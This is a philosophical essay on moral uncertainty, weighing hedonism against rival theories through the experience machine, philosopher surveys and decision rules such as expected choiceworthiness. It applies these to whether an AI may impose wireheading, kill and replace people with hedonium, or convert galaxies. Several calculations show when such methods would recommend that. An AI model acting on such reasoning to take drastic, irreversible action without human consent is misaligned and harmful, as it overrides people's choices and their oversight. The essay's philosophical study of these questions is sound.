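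To check whether the theories object to the pleasure or to how people get it, we can change one at a time. Suppose an AI operates on everyone without consent, and the result is a lifetime of close friendship and brilliant work in mathematics, with no electrode or constant bliss. A maximising objective-list theorist might be tempted to accept this, but contractualists, Kantians and rights theorists would reject it almost as firmly as they reject imposed wireheading. If we instead keep the bliss and remove the coercion, we return to the case of the woman at the clinic, and most of the opposition disappears.

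Coercion and killing therefore explain most of the agreement. The remaining objection, that bliss alone leaves out too much of what is good, comes mainly from theories that count more than pleasure as good. A ban on engineered pleasure would stop the woman from having her implant but would still let an AI force everyone to do mathematics.

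## Whether hedonism is credible enough to block the prohibition

Under the near-unanimous rule, whether imposed wireheading is prohibited depends on how much credence is given to the few theories that accept it. Many philosophers give very little to the best known of these, hedonistic utilitarianism, because they think hedonism about well-being is false. The reason they most often give is the experience machine thought experiment.

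### The experience machine as an argument

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can give people any experience they want. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but you believe that you are writing a great novel or making a friend, and you have forgotten about the tank. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life, and expects most readers to refuse. As an argument against hedonism, this runs as follows:

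1. If hedonism is true, a life with more pleasure is always better for the person who lives it.
2. Life in the machine would have more pleasure than the life you would otherwise lead.
3. Life in the machine would not be better for you.
4. So hedonism is false.

Premise 2 is a stipulation, so the argument depends on premise 3. The main support for premise 3 is that people refuse. Nozick thinks they refuse because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. Finally, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could build.

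Even if everyone refused to plug in, premise 3 wouldn't follow directly. Most people value wealth, but that doesn't show that everyone should. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore recommends reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is good in itself. Nozick similarly wrote in 1989 that connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. Hedonists can reply to this version of the argument by giving a better explanation of the refusals.

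The experience machine is an imperfect analogy for wireheading. Like someone in the machine, a wirehead does nothing, and after twenty years it would be hard to call her witty or courageous. But she needn't believe anything false, so someone who objects mainly to the machine's deception has less reason to object to wireheading. However, she gives up simulated novels and friends as well as real ones, and a person who would enjoy a rich life in the machine may not want uninterrupted bliss.

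### Why people refuse

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students in marketing and philosophy classes and asked them to explain their choices. Of these, 66 (84%) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of them rejected part of the story, for example because they worried that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had tried to exclude that reason. A hedonistic utilitarian could share this concern, since she might do more good outside the machine.

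Another possible explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in a 2010 study by reversing the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now unplug. He told a third of them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third nothing about their real lives. In the prison group, 13% wanted to unplug, compared with 50% in the artist group and 54% in the group told nothing.

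The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13% figure without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. The figure is three students out of 24, and the prison gave them a very good reason to stay in the machine. The other two groups split about evenly, though nearly everyone in them should have unplugged if people cared only about reality, and hardly anyone if people cared only about keeping the life they knew. De Brigard still attributes the choices to status quo bias and adds risk aversion in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), but groups of 24 are too small to show how much either contributes.

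De Brigard's reversal also replaces one status quo with another, since the machine is now the familiar option. Weijers tried to remove status quo bias altogether. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 80 students had to decide where Boris should spend the rest of his life, thinking only of what was best for him. This time 54.5% chose the machine.

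That is a change of about 40 percentage points from Nozick's version, but status quo bias may explain only a small part of it. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers breaks the change into stages. Removing various distractions from Nozick's story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and Boris's divided past for the remaining 12. Weijers concluded only that the improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter to well-being.

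The 2018 talk also reports later tests with American adults recruited online. Of 140 people offered a machine with more pleasure and no illness, 42% thought they should accept. Of another 101 people, who were told that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% thought they should accept. The higher share in the second group supports an objection by Basil Smith, which Weijers discusses in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019). Smith thinks it is perfectly rational to want to keep people and places one values, so preferring one's present life needn't be a bias.

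Weijers infers that people matter more to us than reality does. But this doesn't help the hedonist much, because the machine offered enhanced copies of participants' favourite people, and participants were still less willing to enter when the real people remained outside. They seem to value real friends for more than the pleasure of their company, unless they were worrying about their friends' feelings, which Weijers had told them to ignore.

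Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, offers another explanation of the vote for Boris's machine. People may think that reality is good in itself but that enough pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland told 81 online participants that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 said he should choose reality.

This result shows that few people are certain of hedonism, but many could still think it fairly probable. By dominance, even someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should choose reality if it is equally pleasant, since she might be wrong. Participants also could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that everyone had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

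### A pill, and a machine for everyone

Two other experiments come closer to wireheading because they remove the simulated world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, the share who would accept rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a different thought experiment, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. That makes it less useful for testing the value of reality, but more useful here. About half of the participants would accept engineered pleasure that left them in touch with the world. Even more, 89%, would take a pill that improved their general functioning, so most didn't object to altering themselves.

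Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being plugged into a machine that gives constant pleasure, like a heroin high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought this a good future that we should want to achieve. Participants may have pictured the bliss as boring or disgusting, which would contradict the description they were given. They may also have been judging whether it was right to plug everyone in, rather than whether the people in the machine would be well off. Still, this is the nearest thing to a poll on imposed wireheading, and few participants favored it.

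### What philosophers believe

In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to answer a long list of philosophical questions, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey. As Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report, 13.3% of those who answered would enter the experience machine, 76.9% would not, and the rest gave some other answer. Around 970 philosophers also answered a question about well-being:

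| View of well-being | Accept or lean toward it | Chose it and no other view |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Objective list | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Other | 20.1% | |

Experientialism is the view that only experiences affect how well a person's life goes. Some experientialists value experiences other than pleasure, so there must be somewhat fewer hedonists than the first row suggests. There must be even fewer hedonistic utilitarians, because they also have to accept utilitarianism.

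In the same survey, 30.6% accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. If hedonists were no more likely than other philosophers to be consequentialists, hedonistic consequentialists would make up

0.127 × 0.306 ≈ 3.9%

of the profession. Hedonists probably are more likely to be consequentialists, so the real share may be higher. But even if every hedonist were a utilitarian, it couldn't exceed 12.7%.

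### Why a share of philosophers is not a credence

These percentages can't be put straight into the near-unanimous rule because they count people, while the rule uses credences, which measure how confident someone is in a view. Suppose 13 philosophers in every 100 lean toward hedonism and each gives it 60% credence. If the other 87 each give it 2%, the average credence is about 9.5%. If they each give it 10%, the average is about 16.5%. A survey of which view people favoured would show 13% for hedonism in both cases, but a 90% rule could give different verdicts.

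Philosophers' average opinion also may not be a good guide to the truth. Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that it is, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Their respondents were also overwhelmingly trained in the analytic tradition, where textbooks long presented the experience machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism. That training may explain both their hostility to hedonism and their refusals to enter the machine.

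Philosophers also don't seem much better than anyone else at judging the experience machine. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or resisted some part of the story, compared with 39% of laypeople. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the story were only slightly more consistent than laypeople's.

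Despite those caveats, the survey can show how sensitive the prohibition is to small differences in credence. The table treats each of three possible figures as if it were one person's credence in the theories that accept imposed wireheading.

| Basis for the figure | Accepting credence | Rejecting credence | 85% rule | 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonists who are also consequentialists, if the views are independent | 3.9% | 96.1% | Forbidden | Forbidden |
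| Everyone who chose hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% | 87.3% | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The same, plus 5% for other theories that accept it | 17.7% | 82.3% | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row matters because some desire theories and strict negative utilitarianism may also accept imposed wireheading. The survey does not show how much credence those theories deserve. Someone who started with the lowest figure for hedonism would have to give them another 6.1% of their credence before a 90% rule stopped prohibiting imposed wireheading.

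### What can be said for hedonism

If the case for hedonism were very weak, low credence would be reasonable whatever the survey found. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), a book about the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick argued that, on careful reflection, nothing seems good unless it is related to some being's consciousness. A mountain nobody will ever see may be beautiful, but it is hard to say whom its beauty benefits. This supports the view that value requires experience, but a pluralist could accept that view and still hold that experiences of real friendship are better than equally pleasant experiences of fake friendship.

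De Lazari-Radek and Singer also reply to people who compare two lives that feel the same from inside, one in reality and one in a machine. They argue that only the real life contributes something to the world, so we may prefer it because it is morally better, even if it is no better for the person living it. Rowland told participants to ignore the effects on other people and still found that a large majority preferred reality. But people may be unable to set aside moral feelings on request.

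A more ambitious defence comes from Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*. Sinhababu concedes that hedonism is counterintuitive, and argues that moral intuitions are too unreliable for this to matter:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about basic moral questions, so moral error is widespread.
3. When error about a topic is widespread, we should keep only those beliefs that come from a reliable process.
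4. Introspection of our own experience is reliable, and it reveals that pleasure is good.
5. No other reliable process tells us that anything is good or right.
6. So we should give up all our moral beliefs, except that pleasure is good and whatever follows from that.

For premise 2, Sinhababu cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. The poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. For premise 4, Sinhababu argues that we can recognise that pleasure is good by looking inward, just as we can recognise that our experience of yellow is bright when we see a lemon.

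If this argument works, it undermines the idea of a shared prohibition. Sinhababu points out that people can agree on a moral belief because the same unreliable process affected all of them. Perhaps every culture teaches children to support their elderly parents because parents everywhere control what children learn. Similarly, theories of rights, desire and virtue might all condemn imposed wireheading because they developed from intuitions that evolution or upbringing gave us. Their agreement would then be weak evidence, and counting each theory separately would not make it stronger.

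Carlsmith's *Against meta-ethical hedonism* disputes the inference from introspection to value. Even if introspection gives us unusually direct knowledge of what pleasure is like, we learn from it only that pleasure feels good, which is a description of an experience. A nihilist, who thinks nothing matters, can accept that description and still deny that anyone has a reason to promote pleasure. The hedonist therefore needs a further argument to show that pleasure is good.

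If goodness is something over and above the natural world, even direct knowledge of the natural facts about pleasure doesn't reveal it. Carlsmith remarks that if goodness belonged to eating bricks instead, our experience of pleasure would be the same. The hedonist could claim a special power to perceive goodness, but a defender of rights could claim the same power to perceive that kidnapping is wrong. If goodness is instead a natural property, the hedonist has to show that the word "good" refers to pleasure, and introspection can't settle what a word refers to.

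This seems a serious objection to premise 4, though it does not affect premises 1 to 3. Someone persuaded by both Sinhababu's scepticism and Carlsmith's criticism would have very little confidence in any moral theory, including those that condemn wireheading. Carlsmith also does not attack hedonism in general. He thinks there are interesting arguments for it, and warns against casual scorn for hedonium, which might feel sublime and full of energy rather than like a drugged stupor.

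Sinhababu's argument also supports hedonism better than it supports hedonistic utilitarianism, which he says needs further principles. A woman may learn by introspection that her own pleasure is good, but it is hard to see how introspection could show her that a stranger's pleasure can compensate for her death.

### The charge of circularity

Someone who excludes hedonistic utilitarianism from the credible moral theories because it endorses wireheading can then truthfully say that every credible theory condemns wireheading, but the method of selection guaranteed that result. The same method could produce a consensus for vegetarianism by excluding every theory that permits eating meat. Agreement among theories chosen this way adds no support beyond the original intuition that wireheading is bad.

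In 1989, Nozick warned hedonists that someone who feels reluctant to plug in, but then decides it must be fine because only experiences can matter, misses a chance to test that belief. A critic of hedonism who never lets a theory's arguments count against an intuition makes much the same mistake in reverse.

It is still reasonable to lower one's credence in a theory because of what it implies about a case. Suppose a woman starts with 20% credence in hedonistic utilitarianism, and gives the rest to theories that reject imposed wireheading. She then notices how appalled she is by the case. If she would be three times as likely to feel this if the theory were false as if it were true, her credence should fall to

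0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 3) ≈ 7.7%.

The rejecting credence rises from 80% to about 92%, and a 90% rule now forbids imposed wireheading. But if status quo bias and a dislike of electrodes would produce much the same feeling whether or not hedonism is true, the feeling might be only one and a half times as likely if hedonism is false. The rejecting credence would then rise only to about 86%, and the 90% rule would not forbid imposed wireheading. So the experiments on bias affect the verdict even though they don't show whether hedonism is true.

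Her reasoning is legitimate as long as she counts her intuition only once. She may use it to lower her credence in hedonism, but she may not then treat the agreement of the remaining theories as new evidence for the intuition. The prohibition rests on her intuition together with her other reasons for doubting hedonism, and someone who doesn't share the intuition has no reason to join her in lowering their credence in hedonism from 20% to 7.7%.

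She should also ask which part of the theory her intuition counts against. Carlsmith describes a physicist, Phoebe, who has declared in a notarised statement that nobody may put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, kidnaps her and puts her in one, leaving a perfect android in her place so that her family won't notice. Carlsmith's reaction is that Allan has violated Phoebe's will, whether or not he has made her life worse. This reaction is evidence against the utilitarian claim that Allan acted rightly, but it is much weaker evidence against hedonism about well-being, since a hedonist can agree that Phoebe should decide for herself.

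### Testing theories without the electrode

Someone could avoid the circle by setting her credences before she considers any case of engineered pleasure. She could use Nozick's comparison of two lives with the same total happiness, one that gets steadily happier and one that gets steadily sadder. Most people would prefer the first, and Nozick thinks they would even give up some happiness to have it. That counts against the view that only the total matters, although a hedonist may suspect that people are imagining the extra pleasure of looking forward to better times.

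Nozick also describes parents who wouldn't want their child's happiness to depend entirely on deceptions, such as critics secretly sneering at the child's work and a spouse having secret affairs. This story involves no technology to distrust, but it still tests the value of reality, so it isn't fully independent of the experience machine.

We can also test a theory without using verdicts on cases, by asking whether it is consistent, whether it explains many judgements with few assumptions, and whether we have a plausible way of knowing that it is true. Hedonism about well-being is simple, and it easily explains why torture is bad for people and for dogs. Its account of how we know that pleasure alone is good looks much weaker after Carlsmith's criticism, but an objective-list theorist has to explain how we know that friendship and knowledge are good, which may be just as difficult. These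 tests seem unlikely to reduce our credence in hedonism to the tiny level at which we could ignore it. They would also leave a good deal of room for disagreement over the exact figure, and under a 90% rule a few percentage points can decide whether hedonism blocks the prohibition.

### How many theories are there?

Some people might give every theory on a list equal weight instead of setting credences one by one. The result then depends on how the list divides the theories. If it contains hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective-list theory, hedonism gets a third. If someone splits objective-list theory into nine versions with different goods, hedonism gets one part in eleven, or about 9%. That is too little to block a 90% rule by itself, although there is no new evidence against hedonism. A hedonist could restore the block by listing Bentham's, Mill's and Feldman's versions of hedonism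 separately.

Even the survey's figure for hedonism or experientialism depends on how we count. It is 10.1% if we count only the philosophers who chose no other view, and 12.7% if we include those who also endorsed another. It rises to about 15% if we leave out everyone in the "other" row and compare only the endorsements of the three named views. But that row includes some philosophers who wrote in a hybrid theory of well-being, and leaving them out treats them as if they had no opinion.

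Because the near-unanimous rule adds up credence instead of counting theories, dividing hedonism into more versions matters only if those versions disagree about a case. Suppose someone gives hedonism 12% credence: 4% to hedonistic utilitarianism, 3% to a version that maximises pleasure only for existing people, and 5% to a version that forbids using people without their consent. She also gives 3% to a summative desire theory and 2% to strict negative utilitarianism, both of which permit imposed wireheading and painless replacement. The rest of her credence goes to theories that forbid both practices.

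Theories that accept imposed wireheading have a combined credence of 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12%, so theories with 88% reject it. The version of hedonism that cares only about existing people accepts imposed wireheading but rejects replacement, so for replacement the split is 9% to 91%. A 90% rule would therefore forbid the AI from killing everyone and turning them into hedonium, but would allow it to put an electrode in every living person's head.

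## Weighing theories by their probability and their stakes

The near-unanimous rule adds up the credence against an outcome but doesn't account for how bad it is under each theory. If imposed wireheading is slightly worse than ordinary life under one theory and the worst crime in history under another, the two theories count equally. Philosophers of moral uncertainty disagree about whether stakes should matter as well as probability, and their methods can give opposite answers about wireheading.

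To compare the methods, suppose a woman gives 13% credence to hedonistic utilitarianism and 87% to rival theories. The 13% is close to the share of surveyed philosophers who lean toward hedonism or something like it. For simplicity, suppose also that on every rival theory, imposed wireheading is wrong and it is better to fill the galaxies with flourishing civilisations than with hedonium.

### My Favourite Theory

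The simplest method is My Favourite Theory. As MacAskill and colleagues define it, an option is appropriate if and only if it is permissible under the theory the person has most credence in. If hedonism's rivals are treated as a single theory with 87% credence, this method rules out both the electrodes and the hedonium.

But suppose the rivals are ten theories with 8.7% each. Hedonistic utilitarianism is now her favourite theory, at 13%. The method recommends putting electrodes in everyone if an AI's only other option is to leave them alone, and turning everyone into hedonium if the AI can make it. If she then notices that her hedonism is really two theories with 6.5% each, both recommendations disappear. The method therefore has the same weakness as a credence cutoff for each theory, because its verdict depends on how someone counts the theories.

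Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, propose counting two theories as one only if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. This makes the counting less arbitrary but leaves every theory with very little credence. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. She is unsure how much extra weight, so her prioritarianism divides into 98 theories with 1% each. Under My Favourite Theory, she should follow utilitarianism even when it conflicts with all 98 versions of prioritarianism. An AI using this method could likewise wirehead humanity because of a theory in which it has only 2% credence.

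Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that the method also gives her no reason to find out what her other theories imply, even those she considers only slightly less likely.

### My Favourite Option

My Favourite Option is the rule that people should choose whichever option is most likely to be permissible. It adds up credence across theories, so splitting hedonism's rivals into ten theories makes no difference if they agree. When the AI has to choose between imposing the electrodes and leaving people alone, the rule favours leaving them alone, which is 87% likely to be permissible, compared with 13% for imposing the electrodes.

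The result is less secure for hedonium on a cosmic scale. If the ten rivals are maximising theories and each has a different ideal civilisation, each civilisation has only an 8.7% chance of being permissible, while hedonium has 13%, so the method selects hedonium. It would not if the hedonists disagreed about which minds feel the most pleasure, or if the ten civilisations counted as one option.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly object that My Favourite Option does not account for stakes. Suppose someone is 51% confident that harming people is no worse than letting them come to harm, and 49% confident that it is much worse. She could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Doing so would be gravely wrong on the second view, whereas doing nothing would be only slightly wrong on the first. Causing the harm seems reckless, but My Favourite Option recommends it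 because the first view is more likely.

A method that ignores stakes rejects wireheading as long as hedonism has a probability of only 13%. If that probability rose to 51%, the same method would require wireheading everyone, however monstrous that would be according to the other theories.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

People routinely let stakes outweigh probability when they are unsure of the facts. Greaves and Ord give the example of someone who locks her bicycle although the chance of a theft that day is below 5%, because turning a key is a minor inconvenience compared with losing the bicycle. MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should treat moral uncertainty the same way. We don't use one decision rule for uncertainty about biology and another for uncertainty about chemistry, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for ethics.

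On their preferred method, the appropriate option is the one with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Let C(Tᵢ) be the person's credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory. Then

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A).

Suppose hedonism gives hedonium 1 and a flourishing civilisation 0, and all the rivals do the reverse. Hedonium then scores 0.13 and flourishing 0.87. But if hedonism's stakes are S times larger on a common scale, hedonium scores 0.13 × S, and it wins when

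S > 0.87 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 6.7.

A smaller credence requires larger stakes, but no credence above zero is small enough to keep hedonium from winning at some value of S.

| Credence in hedonism | Hedonium wins if S is above |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 13% | 6.7 |
| 4% | 24 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

Philosophers call it fanaticism when an improbable theory determines a decision because it assigns enormous stakes. The word seems too strong for a theory with a probability of 13% and a stakes ratio of 7, but it fits much better when the probability is 0.1%.

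Imposed wireheading has the same threshold. Suppose the hedonist thinks an electrode would add the value of nine ordinary lives to each person's life, while the rivals think it would destroy the value of one. The expected gain per person is 0.13 × 9 = 1.17 and the expected loss is 0.87, so the method favours the electrodes. If the rivals also count the coercion as a wrong equal to losing half a life, the expected loss rises to about 1.31 and the method opposes them. The number of people doesn't change the result, because the expected gain and loss grow in the same proportion with each additional person.

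### What happens as the number of lives grows

Greaves and Ord study cases in which the number of lives does matter. They ask how to choose between population axiologies, theories that rank worlds with different numbers of people. On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of everyone's well-being, and on the average view it is the average. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding up, so a life below that level makes the world worse even if the life is worth living.

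They show that as the number of lives grows, maximising expected value comes to favour whatever the total view or a critical-level view favours, even if the decision-maker has very little credence in those views. Suppose we add one person whose life is happy but less happy than average. On the total view, the gain is the same however many people already exist. On the average view, she lowers the average, but in a population of trillions the drop is almost nothing. With enough people, even a small credence in the total view is therefore enough to give adding her the higher expected value.

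In their examples of extinction and space settlement, by contrast, the total view's stakes grow without limit while its opponents' stakes stay below a ceiling. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If the total view and a person-affecting view agree about the value of helping people who already exist, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. For a plan to settle 100,000 planets, the ratio is about 100 million.

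Greaves and Ord take well-being as given, and a total view need not be hedonistic, so their result doesn't guarantee that hedonism will outweigh other theories once an AI can reach enough galaxies. An objective-list theorist can add up friendship and knowledge across the universe and want as many flourishing lives as possible. The result gives her a reason to settle the galaxies, but not to fill them with hedonium.

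Adding galaxies does help hedonism indirectly, by reducing the weight of some rival theories. Suppose that of the 87% probability in rival theories, 20% is in total views with a richer account of well-being and 67% is in theories whose stakes stop growing. With enough galaxies, the 67% hardly counts. Hedonism's 13% is then weighed against 20%, so S only has to exceed about 1.5.

The surviving rivals may also want different optimal matter. Suppose they are ten theories with 2% each, and each wants the galaxies arranged in its own ideal way. With equal stakes, hedonium scores 0.13. If each theory thinks the others' ideals achieve 60% of the best possible value, any one of the ideals scores

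0.02 + 9 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.128,

which narrowly loses to hedonium. At 70% it scores 0.146 and wins. So the result depends on how much the pluralists like one another's utopias. Hedonists who disagree about which minds feel most pleasure would divide their 13% in the same way.

Critical-level views complicate Trammell's suggestion that the most efficient hedonium might consist of mildly content minds. In Greaves and Ord's example, a person with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level α should act as if she had 50% credence in a view with critical level α/5. If α is 10, the combined critical level is 2, so creating trillions of minds with well-being of 1 would be a catastrophe, while hedonium intense enough to exceed 2 would avoid this.

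Someone could also accept the whole result and still refuse to impose wireheading. Greaves and Ord ask which outcomes are better, and they leave open whether people should maximise the good or promote it only within moral limits. Someone who is certain that people have a right not to be killed could use Greaves and Ord's method to decide what to do with empty galaxies, but never to decide whether to kill existing people and replace them.

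They also consider whether the result discredits the method. A tiny credence that it is extremely good to set cats on fire for fun should not determine anyone's decisions. But they consider their own cases more like buying insurance, because no honest enquirer should give the total view a credence below about 1%, and because its recommendations in those cases aren't repugnant. By these criteria, a 13% credence in hedonism is high enough to count, but most people would find imposed wireheading and replacement repugnant. Creating hedonium in empty galaxies seems closer to their insurance cases.

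### Linear and bounded views

On a linear view, twice the resources well used yield twice the value. *Better Futures* puts the number of galaxies within reach at 20 billion, so perfecting the Milky Way alone would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value on this view. If value is instead bounded, it approaches a ceiling as resources grow, and the billionth galaxy adds much less than the first.

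If hedonism and its rivals are both linear, maximising expected choiceworthiness never favours sharing the galaxies. When a share h becomes hedonium and the rest holds flourishing civilisations, the score is

0.13 × S × h + 0.87 × (1 − h).

This is linear in h, so the best choice is all or nothing unless there is an exact tie. The best choice gives hedonism nothing when S is 6 and everything, including the Milky Way and everyone in it, when S is 7.

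The result changes if the rival theories are bounded. Suppose a flourishing Milky Way alone achieves 90% of the possible value on those theories. If the AI spares the Milky Way and converts everything else, the score is almost exactly 0.13 × S + 0.783, which beats flourishing everywhere once S exceeds about 0.7. Converting the Milky Way too would be better only if S were above roughly 120 billion. So Bostrom's compromise does very well when hedonism is linear and its rivals are bounded, even without any bargaining.

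But Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt that many plausible views are so easy to satisfy. If a view sets a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, and the universe is vast and full of other civilisations, then everything humanity can do is a tiny part of the total. A curve is almost straight over so small a range, so the view is linear in practice. A view avoids this only if its ceiling applies just to the difference humanity makes.

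Even then, the view may be very demanding. Suppose it counts goods and bads separately, with a ceiling on how much each can matter, and treats them symmetrically. One good solar system would achieve at least half the possible value. But if a civilisation spread over 10²² stars used one part in 10²² for something bad, it would contain a star system of bads. These would cancel at least half the possible value, so the civilisation would fall short of a mostly great future.

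### Putting theories on a common scale

All these results depend on S, and nothing so far determines its value. Normalisation rules put different theories' values on a common scale. Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst options the same for every theory. If the only options are hedonium and flourishing, S is 1 and flourishing wins by 0.87 to 0.13.

Applied only to the available options, this can let an option that nobody wants decide the outcome. Suppose the AI could also make dolorium. The hedonist thinks dolorium is as bad as hedonium is good, and that flourishing is negligible by comparison. The pluralist thinks hedonium is worthless, and that dolorium is fifteen times as bad as flourishing is good. Range normalisation then gives these scores:

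| Option | Hedonist (13%) | Pluralist (87%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.946 |
| Flourishing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.935 |
| Dolorium | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between dolorium and the other outcomes takes up most of the pluralist's scale, so her preference for flourishing over hedonium counts for very little, and hedonium now wins. In general, the worse a theory rates the worst outcome relative to the others, the less influence it has over the choice among those others.

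One could instead use the best and worst of all possible options, but it is hard to say what these include, and an unbounded theory has no best or worst. MacAskill and Moorhouse object to using only the futures people could actually bring about, because the scale would then depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. This method implies that, in choices whose effects hadn't changed, anyone who heard the news should have cut the weight of unbounded theories to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd.

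Variance normalisation gives every theory the same spread of values instead of the same range. Suppose there are ten equally weighted futures. The hedonist gives 1 to hedonium and 0 to the other nine, while the rivals give 1 to five flourishing futures and 0 to the rest. The hedonist's standard deviation is 0.3 and the rivals' is 0.5, so equalising them makes S about 1.7, and flourishing wins. With 200 futures, one of them hedonium and 100 flourishing, the hedonist's standard deviation falls to about 0.07, S rises to about 7.1, and hedonium wins.

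Variance normalisation therefore gives theories with one rare ideal more influence when that ideal is at stake. Its results also depend on how someone divides and weights the possible futures. Greaves and Ord conclude that methods of this kind make it harder for the total view to overpower its rivals, though it still can under some of these methods.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much the choice of method matters with an example that gives equal credence to three versions of utilitarianism. The first is unbounded, the second has a ceiling on value and a floor on disvalue, and the third has a ceiling but no floor, so bad futures can be extremely bad. "Common-sense utopia" is a wonderful society that stays within the solar system.

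| Future | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A safe plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If we assume all three theories agree on the gap between extinction and the best future, we can average the columns as they stand. If we also treat a near-best future as the best and a dystopia as the worst, the safe plan scores about 0.53 and the ambitious plan about −333, which is far worse than extinction.

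Variance normalisation scores the safe plan slightly above the ambitious one. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a method that compares the theories in pairs. The unbounded theory and the theory with only a ceiling both treat suffering as linear, so it is natural to suppose that the worst future is equally bad on both. To make their values for that future match, we multiply the whole unbounded column by 10,000. The two theories with ceilings already give good futures the same values, so we leave their columns unchanged. The ambitious plan then scores about 1,670 and the safe one about 170.

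So the same person, with the same credences and facts, should choose the safe plan on one method and the ambitious plan on another. The three theories don't disagree about pleasure and friendship, so the example doesn't bear directly on hedonism. But MacAskill and Moorhouse find that, on both the variance and the pairwise methods, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded theory than on the others. If hedonism is linear and its rivals are bounded, its stakes could likewise be larger, with S well above 1.

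### Absolute prohibitions

Extreme stakes can also count against wireheading. Some theories hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences, and operating on people without consent could be one of them. If we represent such a wrong as infinitely bad, then any nonzero credence in the theory gives imposed wireheading an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, which no finite value of S can outweigh. A similar ban on killing rules out replacement, but neither ban applies to creating hedonium in empty galaxies.

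The same method gives less convenient results in other cases. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure that he should lie, but has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying, which makes lying infinitely bad. Under this method, he should therefore let the ten people die. If he also has some credence in an absolute duty to save them, both options are infinitely bad and the method cannot rank them.

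Wireheading has the same problem. If someone gives even a tiny credence to an absolute duty to end suffering, then leaving people without electrodes is infinitely bad too. They can't avoid this by giving every absolute theory zero credence, because they can imagine evidence that would change their mind. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of discovering that God exists and endorses one of these theories.

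Their main reply is that infinite stakes cause the same problem even without moral uncertainty, for instance when someone gives a small probability to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. They also suggest treating absolute theories as ordinal, so that they rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. The rankings would be combined with the Borda rule, a voting method that scores options by their places in each ranking. An absolute theory with 1% credence would then have roughly 1% of the vote.

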